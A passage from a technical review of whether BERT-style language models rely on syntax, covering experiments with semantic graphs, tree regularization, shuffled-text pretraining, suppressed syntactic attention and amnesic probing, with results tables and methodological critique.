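If the mismatch hypothesis is right, a different kind of structure would be more useful. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) similarly argues that the right kind of structure depends heavily on the task, and that fine-tuned models learn a convention that suits their task.

*Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (Wu, Peng and Smith, 2021) compared syntax trees with semantic graphs, which link predicates directly to their arguments and leave out words such as "to" that add little meaning. In a sentence about a technique that is "impossible to apply" to some crops, the semantic graph links "apply" directly to both "technique" and "crops", while the syntax tree connects them through other words.

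They first measured how well a linear parser could recover each structure from RoBERTa-base's frozen vectors. It scored 81.7 for syntax and 70.7 for semantic graphs, compared with 95.2 and 94.2 for a full parser that could also adjust RoBERTa, so the gap was much larger for semantics. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on GLUE with an additional network that read automatically produced syntactic or semantic graphs. In another experiment, they gave RoBERTa no graphs and trained it on semantic parsing alongside the task.

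| Task | No graphs | Syntactic graphs | Semantic graphs | Semantic parsing as a side task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 63.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 71.1 |
| QQP | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| MNLI | 87.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| GLUE average | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

Semantic graphs did only 0.3 points better than syntactic ones on average. This is in line with the mismatch hypothesis, but it fits the redundancy explanation equally well. RoBERTa makes semantic structure less accessible than syntax, so semantic graphs have more to add. The comparison with plain RoBERTa is also uneven, because the graph versions have an extra network with millions of weights.

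The last column is more relevant to intermediate parsing training. The same semantic structure raised the average score by 0.6 points when the model received it as input, but lowered it by 0.9 when the model had to learn to produce it. Almost all of that loss came from RTE, and the other scores barely moved. Learning to parse can fail to help even when the structure is useful, so the null result of Glavaš and Vulić might be due as much to how they taught syntax as to the kind they taught.

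On HANS, semantic graphs raised accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 68.1% to 71.0% and on subsequence pairs from 25.8% to 29.5%, while accuracy on constituent pairs stayed about the same. Wu and colleagues expected this pattern, because the graphs represent who did what but not what "if" or "before" implies. The gains are small given how much HANS scores vary between runs. As with the grammar-based teacher, structure helped most when data was scarce. With 392 training examples, semantic graphs raised MNLI accuracy from 58.7% to 61.2%.

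In *Syntax-BERT*, by contrast, Bai, Wang and colleagues built syntax trees into pretrained models and reported consistent improvements for BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on several language understanding datasets. These results are evidence that adding trees can help pretrained models, but they don't show how much syntax the original models were using.

### Work since 2024

Recent research on adding syntax has focused on models that predict text from left to right, so it is only indirectly relevant to BERT. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki trained such models so that their attention weights reflect syntactic structure (*Tree-Planted Transformers*, 2024).

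Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, instead added a penalty to the training objective. In a left-to-right model, the vector at each word summarises the text so far. For a phrase that runs from word *i* to word *j*, the method scores

‖orth(*h*ⱼ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(*h*ⱼ₊₁, *h*ⱼ)‖,

where orth(*x*, *y*) is what remains of vector *x* after removing the part that points along *y*. The score is high when the vector at the end of the phrase is independent of the vectors just before and just after the phrase. Training raises the score of real phrases, such as "very happy" in "he is very happy now", relative to that of other word sequences, such as "is very". Nothing else about the model changes, and it needs no parser once trained.

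A 16-layer model trained from scratch with this penalty scored 80.0 on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, compared with 71.9 without it. The score was 71.8 with random trees, so the improvement depended on real syntax. The evidence from BLiMP is weaker, because random trees accounted for 1.2 points of a 2.6-point gain. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) also found that trivial trees, which always branch the same way, did worse than real parses in models based on GPT-2.

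Nandi and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights on MNLI, applying the penalty during the task itself rather than beforehand.

| Model | MNLI | MoNLI | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.5% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 1.9% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the tree penalty | 68.1% | 43.5% | 45.8% |

MoNLI and MED are inference tests that models tend to fail if they learn shortcuts from MNLI. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model almost always wrong on MoNLI, and the penalty prevented most of that damage. But its MoNLI score with the penalty, 43.5%, was below its score before fine-tuning, which suggests that the penalty mostly kept it from learning a bad rule and didn't teach it the correct one. The model was also weak at inference compared with BERT-base, which reaches 84% on MNLI. Nandi and colleagues tested random trees on the model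 trained from scratch but not on this one, so the MoNLI result may not depend on correct syntax.

Two papers from 2026 differ on whether added syntax helps beyond tests of grammar. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* adds trees to existing left-to-right models through a learned gate that controls how much the models use them. Results on syntactic tests improved, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. *GiLT* gave dependency graphs to GPT-2 medium (2019) and improved its results on RTE, SST-2, MRPC and a test of sentence similarity. The comparison model had the same additional training on text without the graphs, so the extra text can't explain the difference.

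*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) trained models on links between pronouns and the expressions they refer to, instead of on syntax trees. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B did better with this training than with ordinary fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a large test modelled on the Winograd schemas. This fits the idea that structure helps when it matches the task, but the match is unusually close here because the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to.

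## Changing what models see or learn in pretraining

Researchers can also withhold syntax from a model instead of adding it. If a model pretrained without normal word order still does well on a task, the task doesn't require the syntax that models ordinarily learn in pretraining. Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). Sinha had also led one of the studies of shuffled test sentences, but the models in that study had learned from normal text.

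### Pretraining on shuffled text

The researchers trained RoBERTa-base models from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In one version of the text, they shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its position. "All species of 'Datura' are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers" became "seeds and species of poisonous, 'Datura' their are All flowers. especially". In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together. In a more extreme one, they shuffled words across several sentences, within stretches of up to 512 tokens.

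Two other models served as baselines. One learned from words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its training text contained almost no information about which words occur together. The other learned from normal text but had no position vectors, so it had no information about word order. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on normal sentences. The last column of the table is the average over seven tasks, calculated from their figures.

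| Pretraining | MNLI | RTE | QQP | PAWS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 73.6% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 88.7% |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 83.8% | 70.9% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6% | 68.5% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| Words shuffled across sentences | 77.6% | 56.1% | 90.2% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4% | 54.8% | 87.8% | 57.2% | 71.0% |
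| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9% | 53.7% | 85.6% | 58.6% | 70.1% |
| None (random weights) | 65.7% | 53.0% | 81.5% | 56.6% | 67.3% |

Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Even on PAWS, where the two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, accuracy fell by less than five points. On CoLA, the grammaticality task, the correlation with the correct labels fell from 0.52 to 0.31, but the normal model's score had a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

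Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining succeeds mostly because models learn "higher-order" co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together in a sentence. The averages seem to support this. Pretraining on shuffled sentences raised the average by 18.0 points over random weights, 84% of the 21.4-point gain from pretraining on normal text.

The model without position vectors fits this conclusion less well. It also learned from words that occur together, yet it achieved only 17% of the normal gain. The comparison is partly unfair, because the model also lacked position vectors during fine-tuning and so could not tell the two sentences of many PAWS pairs apart. But without PAWS the figure is still only 22%. The model trained on words shuffled across sentences had the same co-occurrence information plus position vectors, and it achieved 54% of the normal gain, so the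 low figure cannot be explained by training on stretches of text longer than single sentences. Position vectors were evidently useful even though the words were in the wrong order.

### What models learn about order in fine-tuning

A model pretrained on shuffled sentences could do well on a task either because the task doesn't require word order or because the model learns enough about word order during fine-tuning. To distinguish these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning data and tested the models on normal sentences.

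| Task | Normal pretraining, normal fine-tuning | Normal pretraining, shuffled fine-tuning | Shuffled pretraining, normal fine-tuning | Shuffled pretraining, shuffled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| RTE | 73.6% | 57.9% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 73.3% |

Both explanations are partly right. On MNLI and QNLI, a model pretrained and fine-tuned on shuffled text scored only five to six points below one trained on normal text throughout, so most of the accuracy on these tasks doesn't depend on having learned word order. On PAWS, normal fine-tuning data raised the accuracy of the model pretrained on shuffled text by 16 points, so that model must have learned to use word order from the PAWS examples.

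The model may have learned to use word order without using syntax. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Yu and Ettinger suggesting that PAWS contains an unintended cue, which is how far apart the swapped words are. A model could learn that cue from word positions alone, without identifying which noun is the subject.

Fine-tuning can also hide a benefit of normal pretraining if it includes enough examples to teach a model what its pretraining did not. The researchers measured each task's description length, which Lovering and colleagues used to compare features, on up to 10,000 labelled examples. The model pretrained on normal text had the shortest description length on every task. Its advantage was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, and on PAWS it was greatest at the start of training. Normal pretraining therefore lets a model learn these tasks from fewer examples, even where its final accuracy is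 only slightly higher.

### Probes miss a loss that agreement tests detect

A model pretrained on shuffled text should encode much less syntax. Sinha and colleagues tested this with probes and agreement tests. The first two columns of the table show the share of words that a probe linked to the right head in the Penn Treebank. The third shows how often a probe detected that two neighbouring words had been swapped. The last two show how often the model itself gave a higher probability to the grammatical form of a word than to the ungrammatical one.

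| Pretraining | Heads found, multilayer probe | Heads found, linear probe | Swaps detected | Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | Grammatical form, hand-built sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 87.0% | 66.5% | 81.8% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 85.6% | 66.5% | 76.1% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| Single words shuffled | 79.4% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 80.1% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 50.1% |

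The multilayer probe's score fell by less than eight points when the model was pretrained without normal sentences. The frequency-only model, whose training text contained randomly drawn words and no sentences, scored slightly higher than the shuffled model. The probe must therefore get much of its score from the identity of the words and from its own training on parsed sentences. With a full parser on top of the vectors, the differences nearly disappeared. The parser found 95.4% of heads from the normal model's vectors, 95.9% from the shuffled model's and 95.8% from the frequency-only model's.

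Agreement tests gave a very different result. On the Wikipedia sentences with at least one noun between the subject and its verb, accuracy fell from 91.2% for the normal model to 59.0% for the shuffled one. Most of the original answers were singular, which weak models tend to prefer, so the researchers repeated examples until singular and plural verbs were equally common. Even 59.0% may overstate what the shuffled model had learned. In sentences with one distractor, the normal model gave the correct verb form a probability 25 percentage points higher than the incorrect form on average, compared with 0.08 points for the shuffled model.

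Shuffling four-word groups barely changed the model's probe scores or its accuracy on GLUE, but it reduced agreement accuracy by 24 points. A model can therefore have near-normal probe scores despite a serious loss of grammatical ability. The agreement result also shows that ordinary RoBERTa learns something from word order that it uses to choose verb forms, since co-occurrence alone did not produce the same behaviour.

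Other probes are more sensitive to the loss of word order. Jawahar and colleagues had used the swapped-word probe as evidence that BERT encodes syntax. After shuffled pretraining, the score on that probe fell from 81.8% to 58.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the score on their probe for the depth of the syntax tree rose from 36.0% to 40.2%. Sinha and colleagues applied these probes only to the last layer, and syntax is usually easier to recover from the middle layers, which may explain some of the odd results.

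A later result with the structural probe is more extreme. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, recovered 81.5% of links from BERT-base but only 9.3% from the RoBERTa model pretrained on shuffled sentences. They conclude that distributional information alone reproduces none of their findings about syntax. However, 9.3% is about what a random tree would score. A tree over *n* words has *n* − 1 links out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so it contains any given link with probability

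(*n* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = 2/*n*,

which is 9% for a sentence of 22 words. Simply joining each word to its neighbour would do far better, and position is easy to read from this model, as other experiments show. The probe should have been able to exploit that. A score this low may reflect how the experiment presented the sentences or fitted the probe as much as what the model encodes.

### The word order that survived shuffling

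In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022), Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues explained why position vectors had been so useful. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split the rarer ones into pieces. If the tokenizer splits "daturas" into "dat", "ur" and "as", those pieces stay together in the right order wherever the shuffling puts the word. The model can therefore learn that neighbouring positions are related, and that the piece just before "ur" helps predict it.

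Two weaker cues also survived. Some neighbouring words stay together by chance, especially in short sentences, as "species of" and "seeds and" do in the *Datura* example. Sentence length is also related to which words are likely, since phrases such as "thank you" often form very short sentences. The model can use this relationship to learn something about positions even if the order within sentences is random.

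To separate these cues, Abdou and colleagues trained small versions of RoBERTa on 100,000 sentences and compared the resulting position vectors. Shuffling whole words left clear patterns in the similarities between vectors, and shuffling word pieces left weaker ones. The patterns disappeared when the researchers drew all the pieces at random from one frequency distribution, but returned when short and long sentences had different distributions.

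They then tested whether the full-size shuffled model encodes word order in normal sentences. A linear classifier predicted which of two words came first from their final vectors. With 10,000 training examples, it was 80.4% accurate for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled model and 50.2% for the model without position vectors. Another linear probe predicted a word's position in the sentence. It explained 68% of the variation in position for the normal model, 60% for the shuffled model and 3% for the model without position vectors.

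These probes show that the shuffled model preserves positions through all its layers. They don't show that it can restore a scrambled sentence, because the classifier only had to recover an order that was already in the input. Still, preserving positions gives a model a considerable advantage in fine-tuning. When Abdou and colleagues took the model that lacked position vectors and added them just before fine-tuning, its scores improved only on MNLI, and they attribute that gain to a general effect of adding noise. Fine-tuning data therefore seem too scarce to teach a model to use positions from scratch. The shuffled model didn't have to start from scratch, which helps explain how it could learn to use word order on PAWS.

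The original experiment might also have preserved much more order because Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence. This would rearrange all sentences of the same length in the same way, which a model could in principle learn to reverse. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) deliberately uses such a scheme to change word order while keeping the overall unpredictability of the text almost constant.

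Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with different seeds to test whether the model had been reversing a fixed rearrangement. If it had, its scores should have fallen. Scores on six of the eight tasks changed by less than half a point, and scores on the other two, PAWS and CoLA, rose. This is good evidence against that explanation, but the paper describes the check inconsistently. In one place it describes a new seed for every sentence, and in another a new seed for each fifth of the corpus. The second procedure would leave a few fixed rearrangements to learn.

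It remains unclear how much of the shuffled model's success depended on intact word pieces. Abdou and colleagues shuffled the pieces only when training their small models, which they did not intend for fine-tuning. Their experiments explain how the model could learn about positions, but they don't measure how far its GLUE scores would fall if it couldn't.

### Harder tasks

Abdou and colleagues also fine-tuned the original full-size models on SuperGLUE, a more difficult successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande. In SuperGLUE's ReCoRD task, the model fills in a missing name in a statement about a news story. In its MultiRC task, the model judges several possible answers to a question about a paragraph. The table reports F1 for these two tasks and accuracy for the others.

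| Task | Normal text | Groups of four words shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position vectors | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| COPA | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

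On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the models trained on random words or without positions. It had probably learned nothing useful about the task beyond which answer is more common. One schema is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a model has to identify Sid as the one who explained the theory, and it can only tell from word order because both names fit the context equally well.

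The size of the effect is easier to judge on WinoGrande because guessing scores 50%. The normal model scored 12.9 points above chance and the shuffled model 5.7, so shuffling removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over chance. On PAWS, a model with random weights scored 56.6%, and shuffling removed only about an eighth of the normal model's advantage over that baseline. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were both filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with simple cues, which is probably why these tasks depend more on pretraining with normal text.

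Abdou and colleagues count MultiRC and COPA among the tasks that shuffling hardly affects, where the average loss is 1.75 points, compared with 8.1 on the others. The MultiRC result depends on the measure, though, because the share of questions for which the model judged every answer correctly fell by almost a third, from 21.9% to 15.0%.

These losses may not all come from syntax. Pretraining on shuffled text also makes it harder to learn fixed expressions, the meaning of phrases and facts about the world, all of which could help with a news story. The Winograd result is the best evidence for a loss of grammatical information, because the task was designed so that the answer depends on the roles in the sentence. But the test is small, and the normal model was far from mastering it.

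### What remains of the original claim

The evidence still supports the narrower part of the original claim, that a model can get most of pretraining's benefit on GLUE without seeing a normal sentence before fine-tuning. But co-occurrence alone does not explain that benefit, since a model with co-occurrence information but no position information gained little. The result also does not extend to tasks whose designers removed the easier cues.

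Even on GLUE, the experiment shows what a model needs, which may differ from what an ordinary model uses. The shuffled RoBERTa had to solve MNLI without the syntax that models normally learn in pretraining. The normal RoBERTa might solve it the same way, or might use the syntax it has learned. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the test sentences, the normal model's accuracy on MNLI fell 18 points (86.1% to 68.1%), while the shuffled model's fell about six (82.6% to 76.7%). The normal model therefore depended more on the word order of its input, though some of its loss may only reflect unfamiliarity with scrambled text.

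Clouâtre and colleagues had found that scrambling letters severely hurt the performance of models pretrained on normal text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) instead pretrained small BERT models on text in which the letters within each word were sorted, either all of them or all except the first and last. The average GLUE score was 0.712 with normal text, 0.675 with all letters sorted, and 0.694 with the first and last left in place. The largest loss was on CoLA. Models evidently don't need most information about letter order if they are pretrained without it. A large drop in performance after scrambling at test time therefore shows that a model relies on the familiar form of its input, but not that the task requires that form.

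### Other changes to the training text

A model's vectors may also contain world knowledge that does not depend on word order. Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024), in *Word Order and World Knowledge*, tested the shuffled RoBERTa models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". The shuffled models did about as well as the normal one, but so did the model trained on words drawn by frequency. That model could not have learned from its text which city belongs to which country. The test may therefore depend mostly on something other than world knowledge, such as the spelling of names, and it provides little evidence about what word order contributes.

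Zhao and colleagues also pretrained models on short pieces of text with the subject, verb and object arranged in one fixed order. In English, the models did best with subject–verb–object and worst with verb–object–subject. In Spanish, they did worst with subject–verb–object. Natural order usually ranked somewhere in the middle. These differences have no obvious grammatical explanation, which is another reason not to treat the analogy test as a measure of syntax.

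Researchers have also tried teaching models structure before they see any language. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) first trained left-to-right models on an artificial language of several kinds of interleaved brackets, each of which has to open and close correctly. After further training on ordinary text, the models scored 3.4 points higher on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible continuations, and 2.4 points higher on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. A control treatment added only 0.3 and 0.6 points. As its title indicates, the paper does not attribute the benefit to a head start in grammar. Structured training data can improve a model for reasons unrelated to natural-language syntax, so a gain on a downstream task does not by itself show that the model uses syntax there.

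### Suppressing syntactic attention

Shuffling words removes everything that depends on word order. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) made a more specific change in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They left BERT's training text intact but discouraged the model from developing attention heads that follow dependency links.

Such attention heads develop in ordinary training. One head may give most of its weight to a verb's object, and another to the adjective that describes a noun. To measure this, the researchers picked the best head for each type of relation and predicted that a word's parent in the syntax tree was whichever word gave it, or received from it, the most attention. The share of correct predictions stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. Accuracy on the BLiMP sentence pairs began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep fall in the model's prediction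 error that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 training steps.

The order of events suggests that syntactic attention makes grammatical predictions possible. But scores on GLUE also jumped when syntactic attention appeared, so timing alone would suggest that GLUE depends on it as well. And across 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, the models with more syntactic attention did not do better on BLiMP. To test for a causal role, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

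*L* = *L*_MLM + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*),

where *L*_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words and the sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser has linked. For each pair,

γ(*i*, *j*) = max α(*i*→*j*) + max α(*j*→*i*),

where α is the weight that one word gives the other in a particular head, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. Suppose the strongest attention from "doctor" to "paid" in any head is 0.6, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3. Then γ is 0.9. A positive λ makes the model pay for this, and a negative one rewards it. Because the penalty always applies to the strongest head, the model can't avoid it by moving the same strong link elsewhere.

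The table shows the results after 300,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Prediction loss | GLUE average | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Syntactic attention encouraged | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppression removed about half of the model's above-chance accuracy on BLiMP but reduced the GLUE average by only 0.01. The GLUE gap had been 0.05 after 100,000 steps, so the model largely caught up on these tasks with more training, but it did not catch up on grammar. The jump in GLUE scores during normal training was therefore misleading, because it coincides with the appearance of syntactic attention even though a model can reach almost the same scores without it.

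Encouraging syntactic attention had nearly the opposite effect. The BLiMP score rose slightly, if at all, but the GLUE average fell by 0.11 and the model became much worse at predicting hidden words. Attention that follows parsed links too closely probably leaves the model less capacity for other useful information.

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. Their experiment is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation in timing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The normal and suppressed BLiMP scores differ by 0.13, and each has a standard error of 0.05 from only three runs.

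The penalty may also have removed more than syntax. Many dependency links join neighbouring words, so a model that avoids attending to linked words also loses much of its local context. The suppressed model did spread its attention more widely and put less weight on nearby words, so it might fail on grammar because it represents word order or short phrases less well. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers accept that the model may need something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than the attention itself.

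The suppressed model seems to learn a different strategy. Its loss began to fall rapidly after about 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training. It then improved first at predicting words from long stretches of context, and only later from shorter ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relies on the general topic of a passage instead of local structure, much like a model that treats text as an unordered collection of words.

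They also found that the two strategies compete. A model that started with 3,000 steps of suppression developed syntactic attention sooner once the penalty ended. It was slightly better than the normal model after 100,000 steps, but that advantage was no longer significant after 300,000. With much longer suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened, even after the penalty ended. The worst results came from ending the penalty while the other strategy was just emerging.

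### Syntactic heads in later models

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found the same sequence in models that predict text from left to right. Attention abruptly began to follow dependency links, and BLiMP scores improved afterwards. At about the same time, the models' predictions stopped getting better at explaining how long people take to read each word, and then got worse.

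Aoyama and Wilcox used a penalty like that of Chen and colleagues to train small GPT-2 models in which specialised heads did not develop normally. This reduced the later decline in fit to human reading times. Switching off individual heads in trained models gave mixed results, and Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the sudden change worsens the fit partly by affecting what the model learns next, not only through particular heads. Removing a head from a trained model can therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether it matters than preventing it from developing.

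Two studies from 2026 changed the attention heads of trained left-to-right models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) strengthened three heads in Pythia 1B. This improved or maintained the model's accuracy on BLiMP sentences with long-distance links, such as the link between a question word and its verb, and raised its score on HANS. Syntactic information in those heads can thus affect an inference task as well as a choice between sentences.

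*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) disrupted heads that specialise in relations such as the one between a verb and its subject. This affected the model's syntactic predictions significantly more than disrupting random heads did on one of the paper's two measures, but not on the other. The paper's explanation is that syntactic information also reaches the predictions by other routes, so a model can keep using a relation after losing the heads that follow it most closely.

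## Erasing grammatical information from the representations

Shuffling text and disrupting attention heads can both remove several kinds of information at once. Elazar and colleagues tried to remove one grammatical property at a time. Using a method they called *amnesic probing*, they erased the property from the vectors of a trained BERT-base and measured how well the model could still predict words. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

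### Removing a property from a vector

An experimenter can't simply delete the numbers that represent part of speech, because BERT may spread that information over many of the 768 numbers in a vector. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender bias from word vectors. It starts by training a linear probe to predict the property. For a property with two values, the probe amounts to a direction *w*, and its prediction depends only on how far a vector *x* extends along *w*. If *w* has length 1, the experimenter can remove that direction by computing

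*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *w*) *w*.

The product of *x*′ and *w* is always zero, so the probe now gives every word the same answer. The vectors whose product with *w* is zero form the probe's nullspace, and the formula moves *x* to the nearest point in it.

Suppose two nouns and two verbs have the invented vectors below. The linear probe that leaves the widest gap between the two classes uses only the first number, so *w* = (1, 0).

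| Word | Original vector | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Noun | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Verb | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Verb | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

After one projection, a new probe can still label three of the four words correctly by predicting "noun" when the second number is above 2. INLP therefore trains another probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no probe does better than always predicting the most common label. In this example, the second projection reduces every vector to zero. Real vectors have far more dimensions, but each projection can still remove information unrelated to the property.

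INLP also removes only what a linear probe can recover. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

### Two controls

Almost any change to a network's vectors will harm its predictions, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with a control in which they removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions lowers accuracy just as much, the drop after erasure is not evidence that BERT uses the erased property.

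In the other control, they restored the property by attaching a vector representing the correct label to each altered vector. They then retrained the final word-prediction step and checked whether accuracy recovered. If it doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed more than the property. Recovery is less informative, because the same retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even when nothing had been erased, and the correct label may provide more information about the property than the original vector did. Either effect could compensate for the loss of unrelated information.

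### What BERT lost

The researchers erased six properties from BERT's last layer, just before the model predicts a word. Two were part-of-speech tags, one from a coarse set of 12 and one from a fine set of 45. The others were dependency labels such as "subject", the labels of names, whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

They ran the test both with every word visible and with the target word masked. When every word is visible, BERT only has to reproduce a word from its input, which it does correctly 94% of the time. With the target masked, its accuracy is 57% to 58%. The table shows accuracy after each erasure, and its first two columns of figures are for visible words.

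| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Visible: property erased | Visible: random directions | Masked: property erased | Masked: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
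| Names | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't use at this point. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet erasing them didn't harm the prediction of visible words. This is not very surprising, since phrase boundaries are hardly necessary for reproducing a word the model has been given. When the words were masked, erasing them lowered accuracy by about one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information. In the masked test, erasing it from layers 5 to 7 did the most harm, though the loss for phrase beginnings was small.

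Part-of-speech tags seem to matter much more. Erasing the fine tags reduced accuracy on visible words to 12.3%, while removing equally many random directions left it at 56.5%. The errors also changed as one would expect if BERT had lost grammatical information. After Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse tags, accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often put a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the erasure. General damage to the vectors would not obviously produce this pattern, and removing random directions left accuracy on determiners unchanged.

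Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (*p* = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence against inferring use from probe scores. The phrase-boundary results are better evidence for this conclusion, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The size of the effect also depends on how many directions INLP removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, so the researchers decline to rank the properties by importance.

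### Why the dependency-label result was uninformative

Erasing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 94.1% to 7.1%, but INLP removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so almost any set of that many directions would have ruined the predictions. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 73.8%, which shows that the erasure also removed other information.

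The masked test was even less informative. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the number of dimensions in the vectors, and accuracy was 4.7% for both the erasure and the control. That is probably the score of a model whose last vector is blank, so it predicts the same word every time.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that the results also depended on chance. For fine part-of-speech tags, INLP needed 765 projections instead of 585. With visible words, accuracy was 14.6% after the erasure but 4.9% after the random control, so the apparent evidence that BERT uses these tags disappeared.

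Here the control may have been unfair in the other direction, because it could do more damage than INLP simply by removing more dimensions. For dependency labels, 779 INLP projections reduced the number of independent dimensions in the test vectors from 739 to 110, so many of the directions must have overlapped. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so 779 of them would leave nothing. When either procedure destroys most of the vector, comparing the two provides little evidence about what BERT uses.

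### Mean projection and LEACE

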